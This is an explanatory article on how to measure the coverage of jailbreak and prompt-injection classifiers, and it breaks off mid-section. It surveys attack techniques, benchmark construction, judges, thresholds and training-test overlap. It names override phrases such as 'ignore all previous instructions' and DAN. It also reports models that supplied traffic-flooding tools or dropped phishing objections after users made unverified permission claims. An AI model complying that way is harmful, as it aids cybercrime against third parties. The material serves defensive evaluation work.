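# Measuring how well jailbreak classifiers cover adversarial prompt datasets

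## What is a jailbreak classifier, and what does its coverage mean?

A jailbreak classifier is a program that labels the text going into or coming out of a large language model as attack or benign, so that the operator can block the attacks. Many papers call it a guard, guardrail or detector. It works alongside the model's own safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Attackers often find ways around that training. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), lists more than forty jailbreak classifiers, nearly all from 2023 or later.

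Developers usually judge a classifier by its recall, which is the share of attacks it flags in collections of known attacks. Coverage is recall broken down by kind of attack, so it shows which kinds the classifier catches and which it misses. Both figures depend on what the developer counted as an attack.

### Jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model do something that its safety training or rules forbid. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's user, and defines them by their purpose, which is to get around restrictions on the model's output. NIST lists techniques including role-play, where the user gives the model a persona at odds with its safety rules, and encoding, where the user rewrites a request in a form that the model can still understand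 but that its safety training may not have included.

Test sets often also include plainly worded harmful requests, which have the same aim as jailbreaks but no disguise. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, treats these requests as a useful stress test, since a defence ought to block clearly unsafe requests without relying on a familiar attack template. This is a fair test, but a classifier can pass it by recognising a dangerous topic and still fail to detect disguised requests about that topic.

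A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those the developer gave the AI application. The text can appear in the user's own message or in outside material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. NIST calls the second case indirect prompt injection. In that case, a third party mounts the attack, and the user is often the victim. The hidden instruction may ask for something ordinary that no content filter would flag, such as forwarding a message.

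The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained about people who said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The security nonprofit OWASP regards jailbreaking as essentially a subset of prompt injection, according to the trade outlet SC Media.

The same confusion appears in the data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 public datasets in which a single label, "malicious", covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden system information. Few classifiers are designed to detect all four. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* restricts "malicious" to prompts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful. Meta's other family of classifiers, Llama Guard, detects harmful content. A blunt request for help with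 a violent crime is therefore benign under Prompt Guard's definition but unsafe under Llama Guard's, while an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem is malicious under Prompt Guard's definition but safe under Llama Guard's. If a classifier has low recall on a mixed test set, this may be partly because it wasn't designed to detect many of the prompts.

### Where the classifier sits

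An operator can place a classifier before the model, after it or inside it. A classifier in front of the model reads only the prompt. It can stop an attack before the model uses any computation on a reply, but it has to predict the reply from the prompt alone, and Wang and colleagues note that it may struggle with prompts that look innocent. A classifier behind the model reads the reply, so it can catch harmful text even when the prompt seemed harmless, but *HE-Guardrail* (2026) points out that it has to wait for the model to finish. A classifier inside the model reads the numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. This requires access to the model's internals, which an outside company renting the model over the internet normally lacks.

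These placements can be combined. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced separate prompt and reply classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with its prompt. Some replies look harmless without the prompt. The new classifier checks the reply in batches as the model produces it.

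Anthropic's testers, trying to break the systems, found 13 serious weaknesses in the older pair over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate per query was a little under half the older pair's, but it is based on only two weaknesses. The two systems were also guarding different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

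Anthropic also runs classifiers in sequence to save money. A cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only what looks suspicious, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a more expensive one that makes the decision. An attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so the recall of the whole sequence cannot exceed that of the first classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data and used the second to filter out the false alarms.

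### Four common designs

The most conventional design is a fine-tuned text classifier. Developers train a small language model further on labelled examples until it gives any text a score between 0 and 1. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is one example. Meta trained it on ordinary web text and user prompts, public collections of jailbreaks and injections, injections that Meta generated itself, and attacks from its testing of earlier versions. The classifier uses the score to label text "benign" or "malicious". In an example from Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a prompt that begins by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. The classifier processes at most 512 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer prompts and scan the pieces separately.

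A generative guard is a larger language model tuned to write out a verdict. An early example, Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023), is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned on a fairly small labelled dataset. It classifies both prompts and replies by risk category. For the version in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used both human annotators and Llama 3 to clean the training samples. Llama Guard 4 also reads images, according to NVIDIA's catalogue page for the model, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

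*DARWIN* (2026) gives the exact format of one recent guard. The input is a single message containing the task instructions, a safety policy, a list of unsafe categories and the prompt under examination. The first line of the output must be "Safety: Safe" or "Safety: Unsafe", and the second line names any categories that apply. The categories describe types of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and not types of attack, so a developer needs test prompts already labeled by attack type to measure the guard's coverage. For a guard of this kind, the developer can use the model's probability for the word "unsafe" as a score.

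A linear probe does without a second language model. As the main model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, or activation. The probe turns that list into a single probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets only w and b. Fomin, for example, took h from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message, and fitted the weights to prompts from a collection of 105,000, of which 47% were malicious.

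Cunningham and colleagues apply their probe to every token of the conversation as the reply is generated. This makes training difficult because their labels apply to whole exchanges, while the opening words of a harmful reply are often harmless. They therefore average the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole reply flagged, and weight the training towards the tokens that matter most. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probes did about as well as small fine-tuned classifiers with almost no extra computation. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, apparently because they pick up different signals.

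In the last design, an operator asks a general language model to act as judge, with no special training. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the user's side of 91 jailbreak attempts and instructed it to name the technique or answer "benign". It detected 60 (65.9%). With a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques added to its instructions, it detected 71 (78.0%), gaining 13 cases and losing 2. It missed 18 both times. Since all 91 cases were attacks, these figures don't show whether the taxonomy would also make the judge flag more harmless prompts. A judge's results depend on the wording of its instructions, much as the other designs depend on their training data. Fomin tried four wordings with a Llama model to see how much they affected its accuracy.

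Other methods include keyword rules and filters that detect improbable strings of text, but most published recall figures come from some version of these four.

### Recall, false positives and coverage

Where a classifier produces a score, someone has to decide how high it must be before the system acts. That cut-off is the threshold. The classifier flags a prompt when its score exceeds the threshold and lets it through otherwise. Two rates then describe the result:

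recall = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks tested

false-positive rate = benign prompts flagged ÷ all benign prompts tested

Lowering the threshold raises these rates or leaves them unchanged. A classifier that flags every prompt has 100% recall but is useless, so recall needs to be reported with a false-positive rate. Meta reports Prompt Guard's recall at a 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, recall on Meta's private English benchmark is 97.5% for version 2 and 21.2% for version 1. Other papers report AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

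Suppose that a developer tests a classifier on 200 attacks, half of them role-play prompts and half encoded ones, and on 1,000 benign prompts.

| Prompts | Tested | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play attacks | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Encoded attacks | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| All attacks | 200 | 170 | 85% (recall) |
| Benign prompts | 1,000 | 20 | 2% (false-positive rate) |

The classifier catches nearly all the role-play attacks but misses more than one in four of the encoded ones, so the overall recall of 85% describes neither kind well. Of the 30 attacks it misses, 28 are encoded. The two category rows show the classifier's coverage, and the overall figure is their average, weighted by the number of prompts in each category. A false-positive rate of 2% would be too high for many real services. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which their classifiers would refuse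 0.1%, a twentieth of that rate, of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Some papers report the misses instead. Wang and colleagues use a "pass guardrail rate", the share of attacks that the classifier lets through, which in the example is 15%. They distinguish it from the attack success rate, which counts an attack only if the classifier allows it and the model then gives a harmful answer. If the model refused 20 of the 30 attacks that got past the classifier, the attack success rate would be 10 in 200, or 5%. If the model refuses more of these attacks, the attack success rate falls even if the classifier has not improved.

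Coverage is harder to measure for a classifier that reads replies, because a refusal contains no harmful text to detect. The classifier's recall on harmful replies depends partly on which attacks succeeded against the underlying model. Two developers could run the same classifier behind different models, start from the same 200 prompts, and report different recall.

Coverage also depends on how the developer sorts the attacks. NIST treats role-play and encoding as separate techniques. Wang and colleagues sort single-turn attacks largely by how attackers produce them: by hand, by automated search, with the help of another language model, or by concealing the intent within the text. A handwritten role-play prompt and one generated by a language model would share a category if sorted by technique, but not if sorted by production method. A classifier could therefore appear to cover one set of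 categories evenly and the other unevenly.

Suppose the developer then adds encoded prompts to the training data and tests again. The classifier now flags 92 of the 100 encoded attacks instead of 72, and overall recall rises from 85% to 95%. This improvement has several possible explanations. The classifier may have learned to recognise encoded requests in general, or only the particular encodings in its training data. It may have learned the dataset's formatting instead. Fomin warns that a classifier can score well by treating text formatted like one collection as malicious and text formatted like another as benign. Or it may flag more unusual text of every kind, including a programmer's harmless snippet of encoded data. Counting false alarms again, on benign prompts that include such snippets, would reveal this last problem. To find out how well the classifier detects attacks beyond its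 training examples, the developer needs to test it on attacks from sources that the training data left out.

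## Where do the test prompts come from, and what do their labels mean?

Most test sets for jailbreak classifiers combine a list of harmful requests with a set of methods for disguising them. For example, a researcher can turn several hundred plainly worded requests into role-play attacks by wrapping each in a role-play story. Other researchers collect attacks that people have already written, or invite people to write new ones. "Attack" means something slightly different in each approach, and a classifier's measured recall depends on which meaning the test set uses.

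### Sources of adversarial prompts

Three of the studies discussed below draw on AdvBench (2023), a list of 520 harmful requests. JailbreakBench (2024) has 100 such requests. HarmBench (2024) combines a list of requests with an automatic judge of whether a model's reply is harmful. More specialised lists include CySecBench, which covers ten areas of cybersecurity.

The benchmarking consortium MLCommons has a pool of more than 24,000 prompts for each language it supports. Its first complete jailbreak benchmark used only 264 of these "seed" prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that they first screened candidates by running them on several AI systems, and that people then checked whether each one could sensibly be turned into an attack.

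A second source is the prompts that users share with one another. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) describes an early example, in which Liu and colleagues took 78 prompts from the website jailbreakchat.com and sorted them into ten patterns. People wrote these prompts to use them, which is an advantage over prompts written for a test. But users copy from one another, and popular prompts become less useful for testing as they age. The security company HiddenLayer complains that many public datasets contain too many weak variants of "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a well-known prompt that tells the model to play an AI without rules. Model developers patch such attacks and classifier developers train on them, so recall on old collections tends to overstate a classifier's coverage. Collections with dated prompts, such as JailbreaksOverTime, make this ageing easier to study.

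Programs can also write attacks. Some search for an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Others repeatedly alter and recombine a set of prompts, keeping the ones that work best. A third group uses a second language model to analyze why the last attempt failed and write a better one.

These methods produce prompts in bulk, but the prompts may have little variety. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on twelve published sets of attacks, several of which had 500 prompts. The prompts in one set, SAA, all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes, so recall on that set could have reflected something peculiar to that request. To check, they built a replacement that used the same style of attack with 850 different requests, 520 of them from AdvBench.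 With Llama 2 as the underlying model, one detector caught 11.4% of the original set and 11.2% of the replacement, and the results for three other models were similarly close. The repetition had not distorted the original result, though they needed the replacement set to show this.

The smallest of the twelve sets had 19 prompts, so each prompt changes recall on that set by more than five percentage points.

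The fourth source is organised red-teaming, in which people are invited to attack a model. The HackAPrompt competition collected about 600,000 prompts this way. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. Their nine tasks ranged from obtaining physically dangerous information to making the model reveal a hidden word. They produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial prompts each.

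The rules of such an event shape the data. Many HackAPrompt entries try to make a model output the phrase "I have been PWNED", because that was the goal of the contest. HiddenLayer advises against using the dataset to evaluate classifiers because it has no labels and because the evaluation would end up measuring how well a classifier detects that phrase. The Rome students had little time and few resources, so they wrote their attacks by hand or reused known triggers instead of running their own automated searches.

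### Building a grid

Researchers often make a grid of test prompts by applying every attack in one list to every request in another. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) used a large grid to test a defence that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. The same grid can also test a classifier, and they ran Llama Guard on it for comparison.

They began with 500 requests from CySecBench, 100 from JailbreakBench and 520 from AdvBench, which makes 1,120. They applied 22 jailbreak attacks to every request and also kept the original wording, so each request appears in 23 versions:

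1,120 × (22 + 1) = 25,760 test prompts

This design makes attacks easy to compare. If a classifier catches 90% of the role-play versions and 60% of the encoded versions, the topics cannot explain the difference because they are identical.

The grid's 25,760 prompts are built from only 1,120 requests, so a classifier that recognises a dangerous topic through most disguises gets credit for the same request many times. Each attack makes up about 4% of the total, regardless of how often real attackers use it.

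The attacks also differ greatly in strength. Reš and colleagues had an automatic judge score replies from undefended models on a scale from 0 (no answer) to 10 (a complete answer to the harmful request). The median score was 4 or less for the weakest conditions, which included the undisguised requests, and 10 for the strongest attacks. Reš and colleagues point out that a defence's overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of attacks in the benchmark as well as on how good the defence is. A developer could raise the rate for almost any defence by adding more weak attacks to the benchmark.

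A grid also makes it easy to hold out requests while reusing attacks. Reš and colleagues trained their defence on ten other CySecBench requests, again in 23 versions each. None of these 230 prompts appears in the test set, but the training and test sets use the same 22 attacks. The test therefore measures the defence's performance on new requests under attacks it was trained on, which is an easier task than handling a new attack.

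### Categories of technique and categories of harm

Test prompts can be sorted by harm category, which is what the attacker wants (such as information about weapons or help with fraud), or by technique category, which is how the attacker tries to get it. Maple and colleagues treat these as independent dimensions, since an attacker can use any technique to pursue any harm.

A developer who reports recall "by category" may mean by kind of harm or by attack technique. If every prompt in the test set is a plain request, similar recall across twenty kinds of harm does not measure how well the classifier detects attack techniques. The labels may also be rough. For example, AdvBench has no harm categories, so Reš and colleagues had a language model assign them.

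Technique categories vary much more from paper to paper. Two of the studies above each have seven families of technique, but the families are different:

| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Reš and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Template completion |
| Privilege escalation | Context-based |
| Persuasion | Code injection |
| Cognitive overload | Cipher-based |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Low-resource language |
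| Goal conflict | Gradient-based |
| Data poisoning | Generated by a language model |

(The rows do not correspond.) The first scheme groups attacks by how they influence the model. Impersonation gives the model a role or a fictional setting, and in privilege escalation the user pretends to have special authority. "Data poisoning" here means filling the conversation with misleading examples or escalating by small steps, and does not involve training data. The second scheme, which Reš and colleagues took from an earlier survey, mixes attack techniques with ways of producing the prompts.

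Suppose a developer whose training data already includes ciphers adds prompts in rarely used languages. The classifier then covers one more family under the second scheme, but not under the first, which puts both in "encoding and obfuscation".

Tehabsim and colleagues' twelve sets show how finely prompts can be divided. Three of them contain persuasive rewordings made by the same method and differ only in the language model that wrote them. One detector on Llama 2 caught 73.7% of the 19 rewordings by one OpenAI model and 68.2% of the 44 by another, but only 24.3% of the 37 by Llama 2. The sets are small, but a single "persuasion" category would have hidden this large difference.

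Many attacks also belong to several categories. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, 696 conversations involved impersonation and 624 involved goal conflict, where the attacker sets the model's instructions against each other. The totals for the seven attack families add up to 2,296, although there were only 1,364 conversations. If a classifier misses a conversation that combines three families, its recall falls in all three. Training on more role-play prompts could also raise recall on goal conflict because the same prompts often contain both.

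### Three meanings of a positive label

In a test set, a positive label can mean that the user tried to get round the rules, that the attempt worked, or only that the topic is harmful. The following invented cases show how these come apart:

| Prompt and outcome | Attempt? | Successful attack? | Harmful topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for bomb-making instructions; the model refuses | No | No | Yes |
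| Same request inside a role-play story; the model refuses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same role-play prompt; the model gives instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order to ignore all rules and reveal a hidden word; the model obeys | Yes | Yes | No |

The choice greatly affects a test set's size and difficulty. Of the 1,364 conversations from Rome, only 185 (13.6%) succeeded. In 110 conversations the students just asked, without using any particular technique, and 7 of these worked. To test GPT-5 as a judge, the researchers kept only the successful attacks and dropped those aimed at the system's infrastructure, such as attempts to extract the hidden word, which left 91 cases. They dropped the infrastructure attacks because they considered malicious intent subjective there. GPT-5's recall was therefore measured only on attacks that had already worked on one small Italian model, and its recall on all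 the attempts could be higher or lower.

Maple and colleagues found a similar gap between attempts and successes. Across eight open-weight models, 11.08% of replies to plain harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% when an attack was applied to the same kinds of request. More than four in five attack prompts therefore failed to produce an unsafe reply. A classifier that lets an attack prompt through has missed an attempt, but the user would usually have got nothing harmful from it.

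Some datasets use one label for different kinds of prompts without noting it. HiddenLayer examined a set of 662 prompts named "prompt-injections" and found that the malicious ones are mainly attempts to provoke politically biased statements. HiddenLayer prefers collections that separate the cases, such as one whose 60,000 rows are labeled benign, injection or harmful request. With these labels, a developer can report recall on injections without counting direct questions about dangerous topics.

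In a grid, researchers normally give each disguised prompt the label of the request inside it, but the disguise can change what the request asks for. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that methods that restate a request, split it up or repeatedly optimise it can drift away from the original intent. A model may then comply without providing anything the attacker wanted. If such a prompt no longer asks for anything harmful, a classifier that passes it is arguably right, but the result is still scored as a miss.

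The opposite problem arises when a harmless request sits inside a jailbreak template. Such a prompt can be malicious under Prompt Guard's definition but safe under a content-based one. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) takes the content-based approach in its training data for a small Russian and English guard. Its generated examples include 84 role-play wrappers, 78 of which appear around both harmful and harmless text. A classifier cannot learn from such data that a familiar wrapper is enough to make a prompt unsafe, so it may well score badly on a test set where the wrapper alone decides the label.

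### Who decides whether an attack worked?

If "positive" means a successful attack, labeling a prompt requires judging the model's reply. For thousands of replies, researchers usually use another model as the judge, and the labels vary widely from one judge to another.

Huang and colleagues compared eight existing judging methods on the same replies. They wrote 60 harmful questions, applied 11 jailbreak methods to each, and ran the resulting 660 attacks on GPT-4o mini. They discarded replies with obvious refusal phrases, since nearly any method can judge those correctly, and labelled 330 of the others by hand. They counted a reply as a success only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely and clearly, and 73 of the 330 met this standard. The table shows five of the eight methods and their own new judge, JailMeter. The last column is calculated from their published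 percentages.

| Judging method | Real successes found | Positive verdicts that were correct | Replies marked as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FSJ | 0% | 0% | 0 of 330 |
| StrongREJECT | 25.7% | 69.2% | about 26 |
| HarmBench | 80.8% | 52.7% | 112 |
| PastTense | 75.3% | 39.9% | 138 |
| JailbreakRadar | 98.6% | 23.6% | 305 |
| JailMeter | 94.5% | 93.2% | 74 |

A researcher could report an attack success rate of 0% or 92% for the same replies, depending on the scoring method. The I-FSJ method, which checks for refusal phrases and then uses Llama Guard, classified no replies as successful attacks, but its accuracy was 77.9% because most of the attacks had failed.

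Part of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. Some methods measure whether the model was willing to respond, and others check whether the text breaks a company's safety policy. Huang and colleagues labelled the replies by a different standard and designed JailMeter around it, which gives JailMeter an advantage here. The comparison is still useful because papers report the output of all these methods as "attack success rate".

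A stricter standard can reduce the number of successes much further. When Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 replies that HarmBench's judging method had marked as harmful, only 3 contained what they considered actionable harm. The sample is small, and if it was random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. Even 20% is far below the 53% in the table, which counts replies that answered the question, whether or not anyone could act on them. Because of this audit, Tehabsim and colleagues interpret their recall figures as the share of attack prompts detected and make no claim about how much harm the detectors would prevent.

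Human judges are also an imperfect reference. Reš and colleagues had five people score 1,104 replies for compliance. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Maple and colleagues, by contrast, found that their human raters agreed more than expected, while their language-model judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. Maple and colleagues also had to exclude one of their twelve attacks from the results because of a limitation in the automatic judging.

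For a classifier that reads prompts, these errors matter when a developer builds a test set only from attacks judged successful. A lenient judge such as JailbreakRadar would fill the test set with failed attempts, while a strict one would leave few prompts to test. For a classifier that reads replies, the judge's mistakes become wrong labels.

### Prompts the classifier has already seen

Public datasets are convenient for both training and testing classifiers, so the same prompts are often used for both. A classifier may then flag a test prompt because that prompt was in its training data. Fomin warns about a less direct problem, in which a classifier learns a collection's formatting.

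Oblakov and colleagues audited their own guard for such overlap. They compared each test prompt with all the text in the 464,092 examples of their training corpus. They counted a prompt as overlapping if it matched a training text exactly, or if enough of its word sequences also occurred in one. To test the scan, they deliberately added test prompts to the corpus and confirmed that the scan found them.

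At least 27.1% of the Russian prompt-injection test set overlapped with the training data, because the developers had used the set's original source for training. The guard's recall on this set was 99.9%, with 4 misses among 4,417 attacks. Removing the overlapping prompts changed recall by less than 0.1 points. This is weak evidence that the overlap didn't inflate recall, because with only four misses the removal could barely change it, and the remaining prompts came from a source also used for training. Oblakov and colleagues say that the result should not count as an independent estimate of how well the guard generalises.

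The English version of the same test set is a translation of the same 4,417 attacks, but the scan found an overlap of only 0.07% because it compares words within one language. The scan would also miss prompts disguised with unusual characters or spelling, so the overlap figures are minimums. Recall on the English version was 88%, though the gap between the two languages could have causes other than memorization, such as the larger share of Russian in the training data.

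On a third test set, the attack portion of the S-Eval benchmark, the overlap was 10.0%, all of it in one category, which uses public jailbreak templates that appear word for word in the training corpus. The guard's recall on that category was 99.6%. When Oblakov and colleagues removed the category, recall on the test set fell from 80.6% to 78.4%.

This fall of 2.2 points cannot be read as the amount by which contamination had inflated the score, because removing the category changed the mix of attacks. The category held a tenth of the prompts, and the classifier catches nearly all of them, so removing them lowers the average whether or not the classifier had seen them before. To tell whether the category was memorised or just easy, the developers would need to test the classifier on new templates of the same kind that were absent from the training data.

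Overlap does not always raise the score. The scan found that 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, an English moderation benchmark, overlapped with the corpus. The guard's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, stayed at 0.823 when the team removed 199 exact matches and fell to 0.809 under the most aggressive removal.

Oblakov and colleagues had tried to prevent this overlap before training. Their first filter compared sequences of four characters and would have removed 92–96% of the candidate training data. A stricter rule for near matches discarded too many harmless Russian examples on the same topics as the harmful ones. They finally used weaker filters, which were meant to keep several test sets, including Aegis-2.0, out of the training data.

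Another solution is to keep the prompts secret. MLCommons does this with its set of attacks, partly so that developers cannot tune their systems to it and partly to avoid spreading working jailbreaks. Outside researchers cannot inspect the prompts freely, but authorised auditors and trusted researchers can apply to review the evidence. Anyone can check the labels in a public dataset, but they can also train on its prompts.

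### Do the prompts resemble real misuse?

Evidence about what attackers type is scarce. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of logs from people using AI tools for cybercrime and finding software vulnerabilities. The logs came from computers running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The users had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

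Talos found that the users usually just said they had permission. Some claimed to own the equipment they were attacking, and others described the work as a hacking contest or part of a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay people to report security flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* reports that Google's threat-intelligence group saw a similar pattern, with attackers posing as students in a hacking contest.

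One user told a model they were testing the defences of a home network, and the model supplied basic tools for flooding a target with traffic. It began to object only later, when the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another user was sending bulk email to addresses from unrelated datasets. The model at first described the plan as close to phishing, but dropped the objection when the user claimed, without evidence, that the addresses belonged to former members of their own website.

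Talos also saw users split a harmful project across several sessions and files so that no single request revealed its purpose. One group built a platform that gave its AI agents neutrally worded instructions, and the agents carried out harmless-looking tasks without the wider context.

Existing taxonomies have categories for these techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* has one for requests in an innocent-seeming context, which 36 of the 48 students used at least once, and another for attacks that escalate over several messages. But the test prompts are less similar to the logs than the category names suggest. The benchmarks from MLCommons and from Reš and colleagues contain only single prompts, whereas the people Talos studied worked through long coding sessions. The Reš grid also gives ciphers and suffixes found by search a fixed share of the total, while Talos reports no sophisticated encoding.

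The logs are far from a random sample of misuse because they come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and more skilled attackers may behave differently. They concern coding and cybercrime, so they provide little evidence about people who ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. Talos does not report how often each method appeared or how often it worked, so a developer cannot use its analysis to reweight a test set. The analysis still gives good reason to doubt that equal weights are realistic, at least for a classifier meant to stop cybercrime.

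The false claims of permission also show a limit of labelling. A security engineer and a thief can type the same request to scan a server for weaknesses, and both can claim to own the server. The correct label depends on whether the claim is true, which a classifier usually cannot determine from the prompt. If a test set labels the request malicious, a classifier can reach full recall on that set only by also blocking the engineer.

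## How do thresholds, false alarms and averages change a recall figure?

A classifier can catch more attacks by also blocking benign prompts that resemble them, such as a security engineer's questions. Its threshold determines how often it blocks both. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one classifier on the same twelve sets of attacks at two thresholds, and its average recall was 96.5% at one and 57.0% at the other. They had set each threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, but used a different set of benign prompts for each.

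### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, a developer runs the classifier on a collection of benign prompts, called the calibration data, and sorts the scores. The developer decides what share of benign prompts the classifier may wrongly flag, written α (alpha), and puts the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds. With 200 calibration prompts and α = 5%, ten prompts may score above the threshold, so it goes between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. This step uses no attack prompts. In symbols, the threshold τ is

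τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x ∈ C }

where s(x) is the score of prompt x, C is the calibration data, and Q₁₋α is the quantile that leaves a share α of the scores above it. The developer then applies τ to prompts outside the calibration data and calculates the same two rates as before:

realised false-positive rate = |{x ∈ B : s(x) > τ}| ÷ |B|

recall on category A = |{x ∈ A : s(x) > τ}| ÷ |A|

Here A is the set of attacks in one category, B is a separate set of benign prompts, and vertical bars denote the number of prompts in a set. The realised rate will be close to α only if the classifier's scores for the prompts in B are similar to its scores for those in C.

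In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold for Google DeepMind's classifiers of cyber-misuse prompts by minimising a weighted sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. They gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, non-cyber prompts. Other developers keep a default threshold of 0.5 and accept whatever false-positive rate results.

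In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard at its default threshold. It caught 22.8% of the prompt injections in their benchmark and flagged 2.9% of the benign prompts. They had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the false-positive rate down to about 1%, which reduced recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at a 1% false-positive rate on its own test data.

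Jacob and colleagues set these thresholds on the same data they used for testing, and say they should have used separate validation data. Liu (2026) also picks each threshold on the benign test set in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, and notes that this favours the classifiers. An operator has to choose a threshold before the traffic arrives, so recall "at 1% false positives" in both papers is somewhat optimistic.

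### False alarms when attacks are rare

On most services, benign prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so even a 1% false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than caught attacks. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its classifier catches 90% of the attacks. The table shows the results at two false-positive rates. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks.

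| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8% | 47% |

At the higher false-positive rate, eleven of every twelve alarms are false. The table holds recall at 90%, but raising a threshold usually lowers recall, so the stricter setting would usually catch fewer attacks than the table shows. Jacob and colleagues' own classifier caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 65.3% at 0.1%. On the same million prompts, the stricter setting would cut its false alarms from 9,990 to 999 but would miss 295 more attacks.

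Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of traffic that consists of attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same arithmetic for defences against deepfakes. A defence with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 47.6% if attacks make up 1% of traffic, but below 0.1% if only ten prompts in a million are attacks. At a base rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to drop to 0.1% to keep precision at about 47%. Operators seldom know the base rate, so the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

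When attacks are rare, a few extra false alarms can lower precision considerably. Oblakov and colleagues used two different test programs to run their guard on the same 945 model replies, 6.5% of which were harmful. The second program recorded 15 more false alarms and one more miss than the first, and precision fell from 68.9% to 56.8%.

For these reasons, researchers increasingly report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate. Elsewhere in security research, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for rates such as 0.1% or 0.001% when testing attacks that detect whether a record was in a model's training data. Researchers have not agreed on a rate for jailbreak classifiers. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at 1%, 5% and 10%, although at 10% the service in the example would wrongly flag 99,900 prompts.

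Anthropic's production figures are far lower. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it blocked nothing, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the earlier system. In a million exchanges, that is 500 flags compared with 3,800 refusals. These counts include any real attacks, so there could be even fewer false alarms.

How much a false alarm disrupts depends on the application. In a chatbot, it may block one reply. An AI agent works through a task by calling tools such as email search. It may read several tool outputs before it finishes, and a false alarm on any of them can stop the task. Liu replayed 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, and collected 339 tool outputs. The classifier ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of them, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another classifier flagged a message confirming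 a password change.

Liu tested fifteen classifiers on two agent benchmarks, and their false-positive rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from 0% to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so its developer would have had little warning of false positives on tool outputs from a test on ordinary prose.

### Calibration prompts that differ from real traffic

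Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much this kind of mismatch affects jailbreak classifiers. They tested four classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and a simple filter for improbable text, on four chat models. They set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on benign prompts from real users in the ToxicChat and WildChat collections.

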